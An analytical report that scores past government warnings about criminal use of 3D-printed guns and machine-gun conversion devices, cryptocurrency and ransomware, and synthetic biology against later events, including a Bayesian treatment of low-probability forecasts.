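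Printing played a larger part in the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York on 4 December 2024. The gun was home-made, with a printed frame and silencer, according to Everytown. Its barrel and slide were metal, but the gunman did not have to pass a metal detector because he shot Thompson on a pavement. Five days after the killing, police in Pennsylvania arrested Luigi Mangione, who they said was carrying the weapon. He pleaded not guilty.

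Police have arrested other extremists before they could attack. In 2022 investigators in Ohio searched the homes of two men while looking into violent racism among current and former National Guard members. They found home-made guns, a 3D printer, a finished bomb and a device that makes guns fire automatically. One of the men said he had sold at least four complete guns. In 2025 a British court convicted three far-right men who had planned attacks on mosques and synagogues. One of them had printed most of a semi-automatic gun but lacked some essential parts. Edwin Taylor, an analyst at a private intelligence firm, expected more such cases in 2026. In *3D Printed Guns*, he noted that both Islamist and right-wing extremists had shown interest in such weapons during 2025.

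The only fighters known to have used printed guns in a war on any scale are in Myanmar. After the army seized power in February 2021, new resistance groups had few weapons, and some printed semi-automatic guns from a design that had appeared online the year before. They used the guns mainly for training, guard duty and ambushes, and put them aside as they captured or bought military rifles. The police bulletin had focused on criminals and public events, so it did not forecast use by rebels.

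### Devices that turn pistols into machine guns

The largest American police problem connected with 3D printing is the machine-gun conversion device, which the published extracts don't mention. This part, often called a "switch", makes a semi-automatic gun keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger. American law treats the device itself as a machine gun, even when it isn't attached to a gun.

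Police sent the ATF 658 such devices for tracing in 2019, 148 in 2020, 1,542 in 2021, 2,924 in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. The ATF attributes the increase to wider use and better recognition by police. CBS News reports that the bureau also created a separate category for the devices in 2023, which may have inflated that year's figure. North Dakota supplied 980 of the five-year total of 11,088, though it has few people and had traced only 17 home-made guns of any kind between 2017 and 2021. One large seizure could explain most of the state's 980 devices.

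Even so, the growth appears in other data. Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of switches for Glock pistols rose sevenfold between 2020 and 2024 in the 17 cities with complete records. In November 2026, the sheriff of Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced that detectives had seized nearly 1,000 of these machine gun conversion devices (O'Neal, 2026).

None of these national or city totals separates printed devices from metal ones, but both kinds are clearly common. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the ATF (2025) wrote that foreign companies mass-produce the devices and that Chinese sellers disguise them as "dog tags" or "toy car kits". One parcel from Shenzhen to Florida contained 63. Printed devices can cost as little as 40 cents, according to ATF officials cited in *3D printers turn handguns into machine guns* (Spunt and Gibson, 2024). In 2020 the FBI arrested Timothy Watson,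 a West Virginian who had sold hundreds of printed devices disguised as wall hooks, some to members of an anti-government movement. The whole increase can't be attributed to 3D printing, since Chinese factories could have supplied much of it.

The ATF also told Grassley that conversion devices made up almost 55 per cent of the firearms its agents recovered in trafficking investigations between 2017 and 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's other finding that only 5 per cent of trafficking cases involved the restricted class of weapons that includes these devices. A few very large shipments might explain the difference, or the 55 per cent might be a share of that class only.

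Estimates of deaths are weaker still. The federal government does not count murders committed with Glock switches. The Crime Prevention Research Center, whose work gun-rights supporters often cite, searched for such murders committed from 2021 to May 2026 and found 20 incidents with 43 deaths (Weingarten, 2026, *CPRC*). That figure is probably too low, because police can be sure a switch was used only if they recover the gun, and local news reports often leave out such details. But it suggests that the number of devices seized is a poor guide to the number of people killed with them.

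Under the scoring scheme, the public extracts of the bulletin score a miss on conversion devices. Fox News did not publish all three pages, so the analysts may have mentioned the devices in the unpublished parts. The ATF knew about metal conversion devices long before 2013. But nobody seems to have said publicly that year that cheap printers would be more useful for making a small illegal part than a whole gun.

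### Laws on files, kits and pistols

Governments have tried to control the design files, the printed guns and the pistols that criminals convert. New South Wales criminalised possessing digital blueprints for guns in 2015, and New Zealand police used a similar offence in the Christchurch case. In the United States, where people can generally make a gun for their own use, at least 17 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on home-made guns by January 2025, some requiring serial numbers and some restricting printing. *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that California, Colorado, New York and Washington have since moved forward with further laws.

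Regulation has had its clearest success with kits of nearly finished parts that buyers assemble into guns at home. A federal rule of August 2022 treated some kits as firearms, so sellers had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Everytown found that recoveries of guns from Polymer80, the best-known kit maker, fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Lawsuits against the company also contributed. A rule like this works for kits because they have sellers, but someone who prints a gun at home needs only a file, a printer and a few parts.

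Several states are now taking legal action against Glock itself. Minnesota has sued the company over how easily criminals can convert its pistols, and Delaware followed in October 2026 (Reynolds, 2026, *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*). Federal policy has loosened in one respect. CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department stopped enforcing parts of the main law on machine guns and silencers after a judge struck down large sections of it. Conversion devices made since May 1986 are also illegal under a separate law.

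### Was the warning overstated or early?

Printed guns still account for a very small share of American gun crime. The table compares them with other guns, mainly using tracing figures from ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

| Kind of weapon | Number police recovered | Rough share of traced crime guns |
|---|---|---|
| Guns traced to a first retail buyer | 411,207 in 2023 | 80% |
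| Home-made guns and conversion devices together, including kit guns | 27,490 in 2023 | 5% |
| Conversion devices alone | 5,816 in 2023 | 1% |
| Printed guns | 325 in 20 cities in 2024 | Probably 1% or less |

The last share is an estimate. Everytown's full sample contained about 350,000 crime guns over five years, or about 70,000 a year, but it covered more cities than the 20 that counted printed guns.

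Stolen and trafficked guns do not have their own rows because most were originally sold in shops and so belong in the first row. Owners and dealers reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021. Of the guns that the ATF traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, police had found 56 per cent with somebody else, because of resale, theft or trafficking. Only 3 per cent of the ATF's trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021 involved home-made guns. Europe has a similar pattern. Interpol's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized in operation* (2026), which describes a two-week operation in Europe and Asia, emphasises the danger of weapons smuggled out of war zones.

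These numbers support what the National Rifle Association and the gun industry's trade body argued in 2018, that criminals would not bother with the cost and effort of printing guns. This has been true of most American criminals, since a stolen pistol is easier to get and more reliable. (Tetsuya Yamagami, who killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, built his own gun, but from metal pipes.) The argument fails for conversion devices, which cost almost nothing to print.

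The argument that the warning was early rests on the growth in printed guns and on where they have spread. David Pucino, the legal director of the Giffords Law Center, another group that favours stricter gun laws, said that printed guns were spreading fastest where those laws were strongest. This fits the rise in New York and the seizures in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, where criminals cannot easily steal a pistol. The bulletin gave no deadline or numbers, so slow growth does not count against it.

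The evidence supports the forecast of gradual spread much better than the fear of assassins carrying printed guns past metal detectors. In the United States, printed guns would have to keep spreading for years to change gun crime as a whole. If recoveries in Everytown's 20 cities rose tenfold again, they would reach about 3,250 a year, still far fewer than the factory-made guns that police already find there.

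## Did agencies foresee how criminals would use cryptocurrency?

Officials worried about untraceable electronic money more than ten years before Bitcoin. Washington Technology's *Digital Cash* (July 1995) reported fears that drug traffickers and tax evaders could hide fortunes in "E-cash" and "leave no electronic money trail". The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury unit that enforces rules against money laundering, planned to study the subject and hold a colloquium that autumn.

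### RAND's exercise on electronic cash

FinCEN also asked RAND to run an exercise, which produced Molander, Mussington and Wilson's *Cyberpayments and Money Laundering* (1998). Participants from government, Congress, universities, banks and payment companies had to describe the new payment systems, pick out the features that most worried police and regulators, identify the main policy questions, and arrange their recommendations into action plans.

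*Cyberlaundering* (Welling and Rickman 1998) illustrates the crimes imagined in the exercise with a story about a gangster called Lucky Marciano, based partly on the exercise's workbook. Sarah Welling, a law professor, had led a group in the exercise in June 1997, and Andy Rickman had attended a session that April. In the story, police raid the house of the man who runs Lucky's drug business in 2003 and find $5 million of electronic cash on his computer. In 2004 they catch six of Lucky's people with several hundred smart cards, which are plastic cards that hold money on a chip. Lucky also sends money to Europe by swiping a card across a mobile phone, and in 2005 his sales jump because welfare recipients buy drugs with government-issued cards.

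Hardly any of this had happened by 2005. The British smart card Mondex never caught on, and DigiCash, which made digital coins for online use, went bankrupt in 1998. Criminals did use simpler prepaid cards. According to Finovate, a financial technology site, an American threat assessment reported that drug dealers loaded cash onto the cards and sent them to suppliers abroad. But in October 2006 the National Drug Intelligence Center's *Prepaid Stored Value Cards* still described such cards as a "potential alternative" to the usual ways of laundering money.

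The raid in the story came true about ten years late. In October 2013 the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, a hidden website where people bought drugs with bitcoin. The FBI took about 144,000 bitcoin, then worth some $28 million, from his laptop. That part of the story would be a partial hit as a forecast. The rest should not count as false alarms, because Welling and Rickman wrote only that it "could be reality soon".

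RAND's participants agreed that it was too early for a full set of regulations but that industry and government should act together promptly. RAND concluded that talks on standards, clear rules and "vigorous surveillance" could prevent criminals from exploiting the new systems. In *Crime and Prevention*, FinCEN's director, Stanley Morris, similarly hoped to "inoculate" the systems against crime.

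This plan assumed that some company would always issue the money. Welling and Rickman noticed that Mondex users could pay each other without a bank in between, which later worried the police about Bitcoin too. But Mondex had an issuer, which planned to limit American cards to $1,000 and could flag unusual spending. Bitcoin has no issuer, so regulators had nobody to hold talks with.

### The FBI's assessment of April 2012

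Bitcoin started in January 2009. Its inventor used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and has never been identified. Thousands of computers keep copies of a ledger that lists every payment from one "address" to another. An address works like an account number, except that anyone can create one without giving a name. Whoever holds the secret key to an address can spend the bitcoin there.

The FBI finished an assessment of Bitcoin on 24 April 2012, and someone leaked it about two weeks later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked FBI Report Shows Concern Over Bitcoin's Attractiveness to Criminals* (2012). Softpedia's *FBI Confirms Bitcoin Report but Denies Making It Public* reported that the bureau had confirmed the document was genuine. One bitcoin cost about $5 at the time. The FBI estimated the bitcoin economy at $35 million to $44 million, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

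| Claim in the assessment | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin will "likely continue" to attract criminals who want to move money | Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrencies in 2025 | Hit |
| It will likely continue to attract thieves | Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoin | Hit |
| People will likely use it for donations to illicit groups | In December 2020 a donor in France sent about $500,000 in bitcoin to American far-right activists | Hit |
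| In the near term, criminals will treat it as one more option beside services such as WebMoney | They used several digital currencies until at least 2013 | Hit |
| If it stabilises and grows, it will become more useful for crimes other than hacking | Hidden "darknet" markets, which mainly sell drugs, took in about $2 billion in bitcoin in 2024 | Hit |
| It "might logically attract" terrorists, among others | Several groups have collected fairly small sums | Hit |
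| Police can identify some criminals who exchange bitcoin for ordinary money | Police have done this in many cases | Hit |

The FBI document scored seven hits out of seven, the best result of any agency document examined so far, but it mostly described things that criminals already did. Silk Road had accepted only bitcoin since 2011. That year the hacking group LulzSec received nearly $20,000 in bitcoin donations, and thieves released the first malware that could steal a user's bitcoin. The FBI qualified its claim about terrorists with "might", so that claim could not have become a false alarm.

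The FBI's assessment of Bitcoin was less alarmist than its leak suggested. Techdirt, a technology site that often criticises the government, called it "pretty even-handed" in *FBI Explores The Implications Of Bitcoin*.

The FBI's riskiest forecast was about WebMoney, an online payment service founded in Russia. The FBI wrote that criminals had "little reason to abandon" such services, according to Hoffberger's *Leaked FBI report points to fears of Bitcoin's expansion*. It based this on the wild swings in Bitcoin's price in 2011 and a few reports of criminals accepting Bitcoin. The FBI had "medium confidence" in this judgment, a phrase American analysts use to describe the quality of their evidence and reasoning, so it does not translate into a percentage.

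The forecast held for about a year. In May 2013 American prosecutors shut down Liberty Reserve, a digital currency company in Costa Rica, and accused it of laundering more than $6 billion. Criminals who had relied on it now had a good reason to prefer a currency with no office for police to raid. The FBI had listed this feature among Bitcoin's attractions but did not expect it to matter so soon. Digital Transactions' *In Wake of FBI Report, Bitcoin Backer Says Benefits Outweigh Risk* reports that the bureau based its conclusions on older currencies such as WebMoney and e-Gold, which may explain why it expected a slower shift.

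The FBI was right that criminals would want a stable price, but Bitcoin did not provide one, so criminals turned to stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep each one worth a dollar. States use stablecoins too. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, showing that the cryptocurrency received by people and organisations under sanctions rose by 694 per cent in 2025. The leaked assessment missed this, as none of its claims concerned states that evade sanctions.

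Stablecoins also reintroduced an issuer, which RAND had assumed there would be. Tether, the largest issuer, has frozen addresses reported to it as belonging to scammers, terrorist financiers and sanctions evaders, according to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

Chainalysis also estimated that criminals laundered $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Such totals are probably too low, because tracing companies count only payments they can tie to crime with near certainty (Marrinan, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, 2026). Even so, $82 billion is small compared with the $800 billion to $2 trillion that the United Nations roughly estimates criminals launder each year by all methods.

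### Terrorism and weapons of mass destruction

The FBI wrote at least two other papers that mentioned Bitcoin in the same period. In June 2012 Runa Sandvik, a privacy researcher, asked for the bureau's documents on Bitcoin and Silk Road from the previous year (her correspondence is public in *Bitcoin and Silk Road*). Almost three years later the FBI released two heavily censored reports. One heading linked Bitcoin to "Narco-Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction". According to Brown's *Bitcoin is a potential tool for terrorists, FBI warns in 2012 report*, the FBI warned in the reports that extremists were using the currency for "nefarious financial transactions".

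The two unredacted examples were Silk Road and donations to WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents. Neither involves terrorism or a weapon of mass destruction. The FBI blacked out the analysis that might have explained the connection, so it is still unclear whether the warnings were right.

Terrorists have used cryptocurrency since then, but they have mostly relied on cash, informal money brokers, banks, charities and friendly governments. In August 2020 the US Justice Department announced its largest seizure of terrorists' cryptocurrency up to then, about $2 million from al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the armed wing of Hamas. By comparison, the State Department has estimated that Iran gave Palestinian armed groups up to $100 million a year. In April 2023 the armed wing of Hamas told supporters to stop sending bitcoin because the authorities were tracking down donors. The totals for terrorists'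 use of cryptocurrency would be much larger if they included Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation but are part of Iran's armed forces.

Cryptocurrency did turn out to be linked to weapons of mass destruction, but in another way. North Korea steals cryptocurrency on a huge scale, and American agencies say the money helps pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. The FBI may have had something like this in mind in 2012, but neither visible example suggests that it did.

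### How cryptocurrency made ransomware profitable

The idea of locking someone's files and demanding money is much older than Bitcoin. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed some 20,000 infected floppy disks to people interested in AIDS research. His program scrambled the names of their files and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. British prosecutors charged him with eleven counts of blackmail, but a court found him mentally unfit to stand trial, as Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* recounts.

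Popp's scheme had two weaknesses. The program contained the key needed to undo the damage, so experts could extract it and repair the files without paying. Anyone who collected money from the post office box also risked arrest.

Adam Young and Moti Yung, computer scientists at Columbia University, showed how to remove the first weakness in *Cryptovirology* (1996), a paper for a leading security conference. They used a kind of encryption with two keys, in which anyone can lock data with a "public" key but only the holder of a separate "private" key can unlock it. The attack works like this:

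1. The attacker creates both keys, puts the public key in the malicious program and keeps the private key.
2. On each victim's computer, the program makes up a new random key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The program then encrypts that random key with the public key and erases the original.
4. The victim sends the encrypted key to the attacker with the payment.
5. The attacker unlocks it with the private key and sends back the random key, which restores the files.

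An expert who takes the program apart finds only the public key, which cannot unlock anything. A victim who pays cannot help other victims, because every computer has a different random key. Modern ransomware works in much the same way.

Young and Yung also expected victims to pay in electronic money, which hardly existed yet, and their audience did not receive the idea well, according to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*. Young and Yung later subtitled their history of ransomware "The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware" (*Cryptovirology*, 2017).

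The second weakness, the difficulty of collecting the money, lasted longer. Police can trace a bank transfer to an account holder, and the bank may be able to reverse it. In the early 2010s gangs often demanded codes from prepaid vouchers that victims could buy in shops. But a voucher usually held no more than a few hundred dollars, shops in many countries did not sell them, and the gangs had to resell the codes at a discount. Vouchers were enough for a fake police fine of €100 but not for a million-dollar ransom from a hospital.

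Bitcoin removed most of these obstacles. A gang can create a free address for each victim, so it knows who has paid. The victim can buy bitcoin from an exchange at home and send any amount to any country. The payment usually takes minutes, and no company can cancel it afterwards. The gang still has to turn the bitcoin into ordinary money, but it can wait for months and choose a country where exchanges carry out few checks on customers.

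The ransomware CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, accepted payment in vouchers or bitcoin. American officials later estimated that its victims had paid more than $27 million in two months. Chainalysis traced about $220 million in ransoms paid worldwide in 2019, more than $900 million in 2020 and a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023.

Total ransomware payments have since fallen, to $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The fall in 2025 may disappear, because Chainalysis expects that year's total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. The estimate for 2024 also rose, from an initial $813 million.

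The proportion of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Possible reasons include better preparation, pressure from regulators and the discovery that gangs often keep stolen data they promised to delete. But the typical ransom rose from about $12,700 to almost $60,000 in a year, because gangs concentrated on larger victims.

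The number of attacks is still growing. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that gangs claimed 2,627 attacks between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Gangs sometimes invent or exaggerate attacks, so this count is less reliable than a count of payments. Ransoms are only a small part of the harm. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times as much as all the ransoms that Chainalysis had traced for that year.

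#### Did any agency name it before 2013?

Agencies knew about ransomware before 2013. In August 2012 the FBI published a warning with the word "ransomware" in its title. It described Reveton, a version of the fake police notice that used the FBI's name and took payment through a prepaid card service. But the FBI was describing a fraud that people were already reporting, and it did not predict that gangs would use the method against hospitals or fuel companies.

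The FBI described both parts of the later crime, Bitcoin in April and ransomware in August. Press accounts of the April assessment list laundering, theft, drug sales, donations and hijacked computers, but not ransoms. The August warning does not mention Bitcoin. A year later, the Europol-led Project 2020 left out ransomware.

People who studied electronic money were already familiar with the idea of extortion by hackers in 1997. In a footnote, Welling and Rickman cite a report that London banks had paid millions to hackers who threatened to paralyse their systems, though nobody ever confirmed those payments.

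Large-scale ransomware paid in cryptocurrency therefore counts as a failure of prediction, although an unpublished paper may have predicted it. Under generous scoring, the FBI could get some credit for naming a simpler version of the crime.

### Investment fraud and North Korean theft

Investment fraud now costs ordinary cryptocurrency users more than any other crime. A stranger befriends someone online, often over several weeks, and recommends a trading site that shows large, fake profits. The victim buys cryptocurrency from a legitimate exchange and sends it to the site, and the criminals keep it. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to such schemes in 2024, far more than gangs collected in ransoms worldwide.

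In 2012 the FBI worried about thieves breaking into people's digital wallets but overlooked swindlers who would persuade people to hand over their cryptocurrency. The infrastructure panels of the 1990s had also overlooked fraud that depends on persuasion. Swindlers had used earlier forms of payment, so they were likely to use cryptocurrency too.

Hackers now steal far more cryptocurrency than they did in the FBI's early examples. In one of those, thieves broke into Linode, a company that rents out servers, and took about $14,000 from eight customers (Brook, 2012, *FBI Concerned About Bitcoin Usage Among Cybercriminals*). In 2025 thieves took more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency, and North Korea was responsible for about 59 per cent of it (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*).

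A single theft then exceeded that year's total. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking campaign that American officials call TraderTraitor, according to *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026). Binance said it was covering the losses with company funds (*FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

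The FBI's forecast of theft was correct for the "cyber criminals" it described. North Korea's thefts count as a miss, because a government that robs exchanges to pay for missiles has far more time and money than a gang and does not fear arrest at home. A scorer who cares more about the act than about who did it would call the forecast a partial hit.

### The public ledger

Agencies underestimated how much Bitcoin would help investigators. In 2012 the FBI wrote that, because nobody ran the system, police would have difficulty detecting suspicious activity, identifying users and "obtaining transaction records". The first two problems were real, but the FBI was largely wrong about transaction records. Anyone can download the record of every bitcoin payment ever made, while police may wait months for records from a foreign bank.

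The FBI knew that bitcoin's ledger was public. It cited a University College Dublin study that had linked some payments to real people, and it judged with "medium confidence" that police could identify some criminals when they converted bitcoin into ordinary money. But its assessment presented bitcoin mainly as a source of "distinct challenges" for police, a phrase from its title. The FBI's facts were more accurate than its judgment of how the difficulties for police compared with the opportunities.

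Investigators usually start tracing from an address known to belong to a criminal, such as one in a ransom note. If a payment draws on several addresses, the same person probably controls all of them, because the payer needs the key to each. Investigators group these addresses and follow the money until it reaches an exchange. They can then ask the exchange for the customer's name. In March 2013 FinCEN confirmed that American rules against money laundering covered exchanges, which made it more likely that an exchange would know the name.

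Investigators' best-known success followed the theft from Bitfinex, an exchange based in Hong Kong. In August 2016 a hacker took 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million. He left most of it untouched and moved about a fifth through darknet markets, other currencies and accounts in false names. Investigators traced some of these payments to accounts belonging to a New York couple, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. They used a search warrant to obtain files Lichtenstein had stored online and decrypted one that contained the keys to the stolen coins.

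In February 2022 the Justice Department announced that it had seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth about $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein and Morgan, a married couple, pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to five years in prison and her to 18 months. The evidence had remained on the ledger for more than five years, but investigators also needed records from exchanges and the keys, which had been carelessly kept online.

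Criminals have tried to escape this kind of tracing. The FBI's *Darknet Market Actors Likely Convert Illicit Bitcoin to Monero* (March 2020), another leaked report, warned that drug sellers were probably changing bitcoin into Monero, a currency whose ledger hides the payer, recipient and amount. It identified at least four sellers who sent their earnings to MorphToken, a service that exchanged currencies without asking for names. Five years later, Chainalysis found that darknet markets and ransomware gangs still dealt mostly in bitcoin. That suggests a slower change than the FBI feared, but Chainalysis can see bitcoin payments far more easily than Monero payments, so it may undercount the criminals who switched.

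Investigators cannot always recover the stolen money they trace. After the Binance theft, the FBI watched the hackers convert most of the coins into ether, another cryptocurrency, and published their addresses so that exchanges could block them. The hackers spent days swapping the money in thousands of apparently automated transactions, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Federal agents could arrest Lichtenstein because he lived in Manhattan, but they cannot make arrests in North Korea.

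## Has synthetic biology been misused as agencies warned?

Synthetic biology is the redesign of organisms and genetic material, often starting with DNA that machines build to order. Scientists use it to develop medicines, vaccines and industrial chemicals, but the same skills could help someone make a disease more dangerous or revive one that has died out.

There are almost no crimes involving synthetic biology to compare with the warnings, whereas there were plenty involving drones, printed guns and cryptocurrency. No attack with an engineered organism is publicly known. This makes most of the warnings hard to score, because the agencies mostly expected such attacks to be rare.

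### Four warnings, 2003 to 2016

The earliest of the four is the CIA's two-page paper *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, dated 3 November 2003. It summarised the views of a panel of life scientists that the National Academy of Sciences had convened for the agency. The panel thought that some engineered agents "could be worse than any disease known to man". It described several new kinds of pathogen that "may arise over the next decade and beyond", including a virus that would lie dormant and later give many people in their forties severe arthritis. The CIA did not name an attacker or estimate any probabilities.

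The panel was more practical about intelligence work. A nuclear weapons programme leaves signs that spies can look for, such as enriched uranium, whereas a laboratory that makes biological weapons may look just like one that makes vaccines. One panellist therefore wanted scientists to act as "a living sensor web" that would alert the government to worrying research. The FBI later tried something similar by sending agents to meet hobbyist biologists and students at synthetic biology competitions.

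Two years later, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported the answers of 85 experts on weapons of mass destruction. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, had sent his questions to 132 people, leaving out officials then serving in the administration. His survey is therefore not strictly an agency forecast, but it is the only one of the four warnings that includes a percentage.

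Lugar asked experts for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The average answer was 19.7 per cent for the next five years and 32.6 per cent for the next ten, with medians of 10 and 20 per cent. Of the 79 experts who answered the ten-year question, three put the risk below 4 per cent and four put it at 97 per cent or more.

Lugar cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll. The average may also overstate what the experts believed. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the survey and found about three times as many answers between 50 and 59 per cent as in either adjacent band. Many experts had probably written "50 per cent", which people sometimes use to mean they have no idea.

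In December 2008 the WMD Commission, which Congress had set up under the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, made the boldest of the four forecasts. It judged that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *The Clock Is Ticking*, a later progress report by the commission, quotes the forecast with its opening condition, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". In January 2010 the commission repeated the forecast to President Obama and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear (WMD Commission 2010).

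The fourth warning came from James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, in testimony to the Senate's armed services committee on 9 February 2016. His *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016) listed genome editing, which means cutting and changing the DNA inside living cells, among the threats. Business Insider's *The US intelligence chief added gene editing to a list of threats* noted that the list also included North Korea's nuclear weapons and Syria's chemical ones. Clapper was worried about research in countries with looser rules than Western countries, and about how cheap and widespread the technique had become. He said its misuse, deliberate or accidental, might have far-reaching effects, but he did not describe an attack or give a date.

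### What has happened

Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of the attacks in Lugar's questions had occurred since 2005, and no major biological attack by terrorists has come to light since they wrote. Lugar's question about biological attack was not limited to engineered organisms, so a large attack with ordinary anthrax would have counted.

The best-known biological attack of this century came before all four warnings. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. The spores came from a known natural strain that nobody had engineered.

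Most later cases involve ricin, a poison found in castor beans. It cannot spread between people, and making it does not involve synthetic biology. In 2013 two Americans, acting separately, mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and other officials, but nobody died. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin for an Islamist attack, and in 2020 a Canadian woman mailed ricin to President Trump. In July 2024 a teenager in Southport, England, murdered three girls with a knife. Police then found ricin in his home that he had made but not used.

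On present evidence, the Covid-19 pandemic does not fulfil any of the warnings. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, and the CIA has leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence, since January 2025. But in a summary published in June 2023, all the agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all judged that it was not genetically engineered.

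Genome editing produced a scandal but not a weapon. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The case fits Clapper's worry about loosely regulated research, but it hardly supports a warning about weapons of mass destruction.

| Warning | What it foresaw | Date and odds | Verdict |
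|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 2003 | New kinds of engineered pathogen | "Next decade and beyond", no odds | Open case |
| Lugar, 2005 | A major biological attack by terrorists | By 2015, 32.6% on average | Open case |
| WMD Commission, 2008 | A terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction | By the end of 2013, above 50% | False alarm |
| Clapper, 2016 | Harmful misuse of genome editing | No date or odds | Open case |

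### How to score a low-probability warning

The experts estimated a 32.6 per cent chance of an attack within ten years, and that period ended in 2015 without one. A single decade without an attack does not show whether the estimate was right, but it is some evidence that the estimate was too high, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

Imagine a rival forecaster in 2005 who put the risk at only 5 per cent, and a reader who thought the survey and the rival equally likely to be right. If the survey was right, the chance of a quiet decade was 100 − 32.6, or 67.4 per cent. If the rival was right, it was 95 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, tells the reader to compare these two chances:

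0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.674) = 0.585

After ten quiet years, the reader's confidence should move only from 50–50 to about 58 per cent in the rival forecast and 42 per cent in the survey's. The reader's own estimate of the risk for the following decade, which mixes the two forecasts, falls only from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for the survey's median, and for a second quiet decade at the same level of risk.

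| Survey figure | Belief in the rival in 2005 | After one quiet decade | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 32.6% | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| Median, 20% | 50% | 54% | 59% |

At this rate, the reader would need nine quiet decades to become 95 per cent sure that the rival was right rather than the survey's average. A reader who began 80 per cent confident in the survey would still be 74 per cent confident after one quiet decade. Both sides can therefore reasonably continue to disagree over the same quiet record.

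Booker and colleagues ran a more elaborate version of this calculation on the survey's nuclear questions, only as an illustration. Combining the experts' answers with the lack of attacks lowered the average ten-year risk from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent. They still called the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because very few had answered at or near zero. This seems too harsh, since 10 or 20 per cent may have been a good estimate of the risk even though no attack happened.

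The survey looks somewhat worse when all its questions are taken together. Lugar estimated that the answers implied a risk of as much as 70 per cent that terrorists or governments would carry out a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack within ten years. On that figure, the decade that followed had only about a 30 per cent chance of turning out as it did. This is mildly surprising, but it hardly proves the experts wrong.

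### The forecast for 2013

The commission's forecast is easier to score because it put the odds above even and set a deadline of the end of 2013. It was a false alarm, since by then terrorists had not used a nuclear weapon and the closest biological cases were that year's ricin letters. Syria's government blamed rebels for a sarin attack near Aleppo in March 2013, but United Nations investigators found that the sarin had the same hallmarks as that used near Damascus in August, and that the perpetrators of the Damascus attack probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. The Aleppo attack would not have counted anyway, because the commission was concerned with biological and nuclear weapons.

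One of the commission's own members, Henry Sokolski, had already complained about the prediction. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said that it depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". The ricin letters nearly met that standard. But members of the public reading about weapons of mass destruction would have imagined something far worse, and the commission put the prediction in the first line of its summary. Graham answered that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars.

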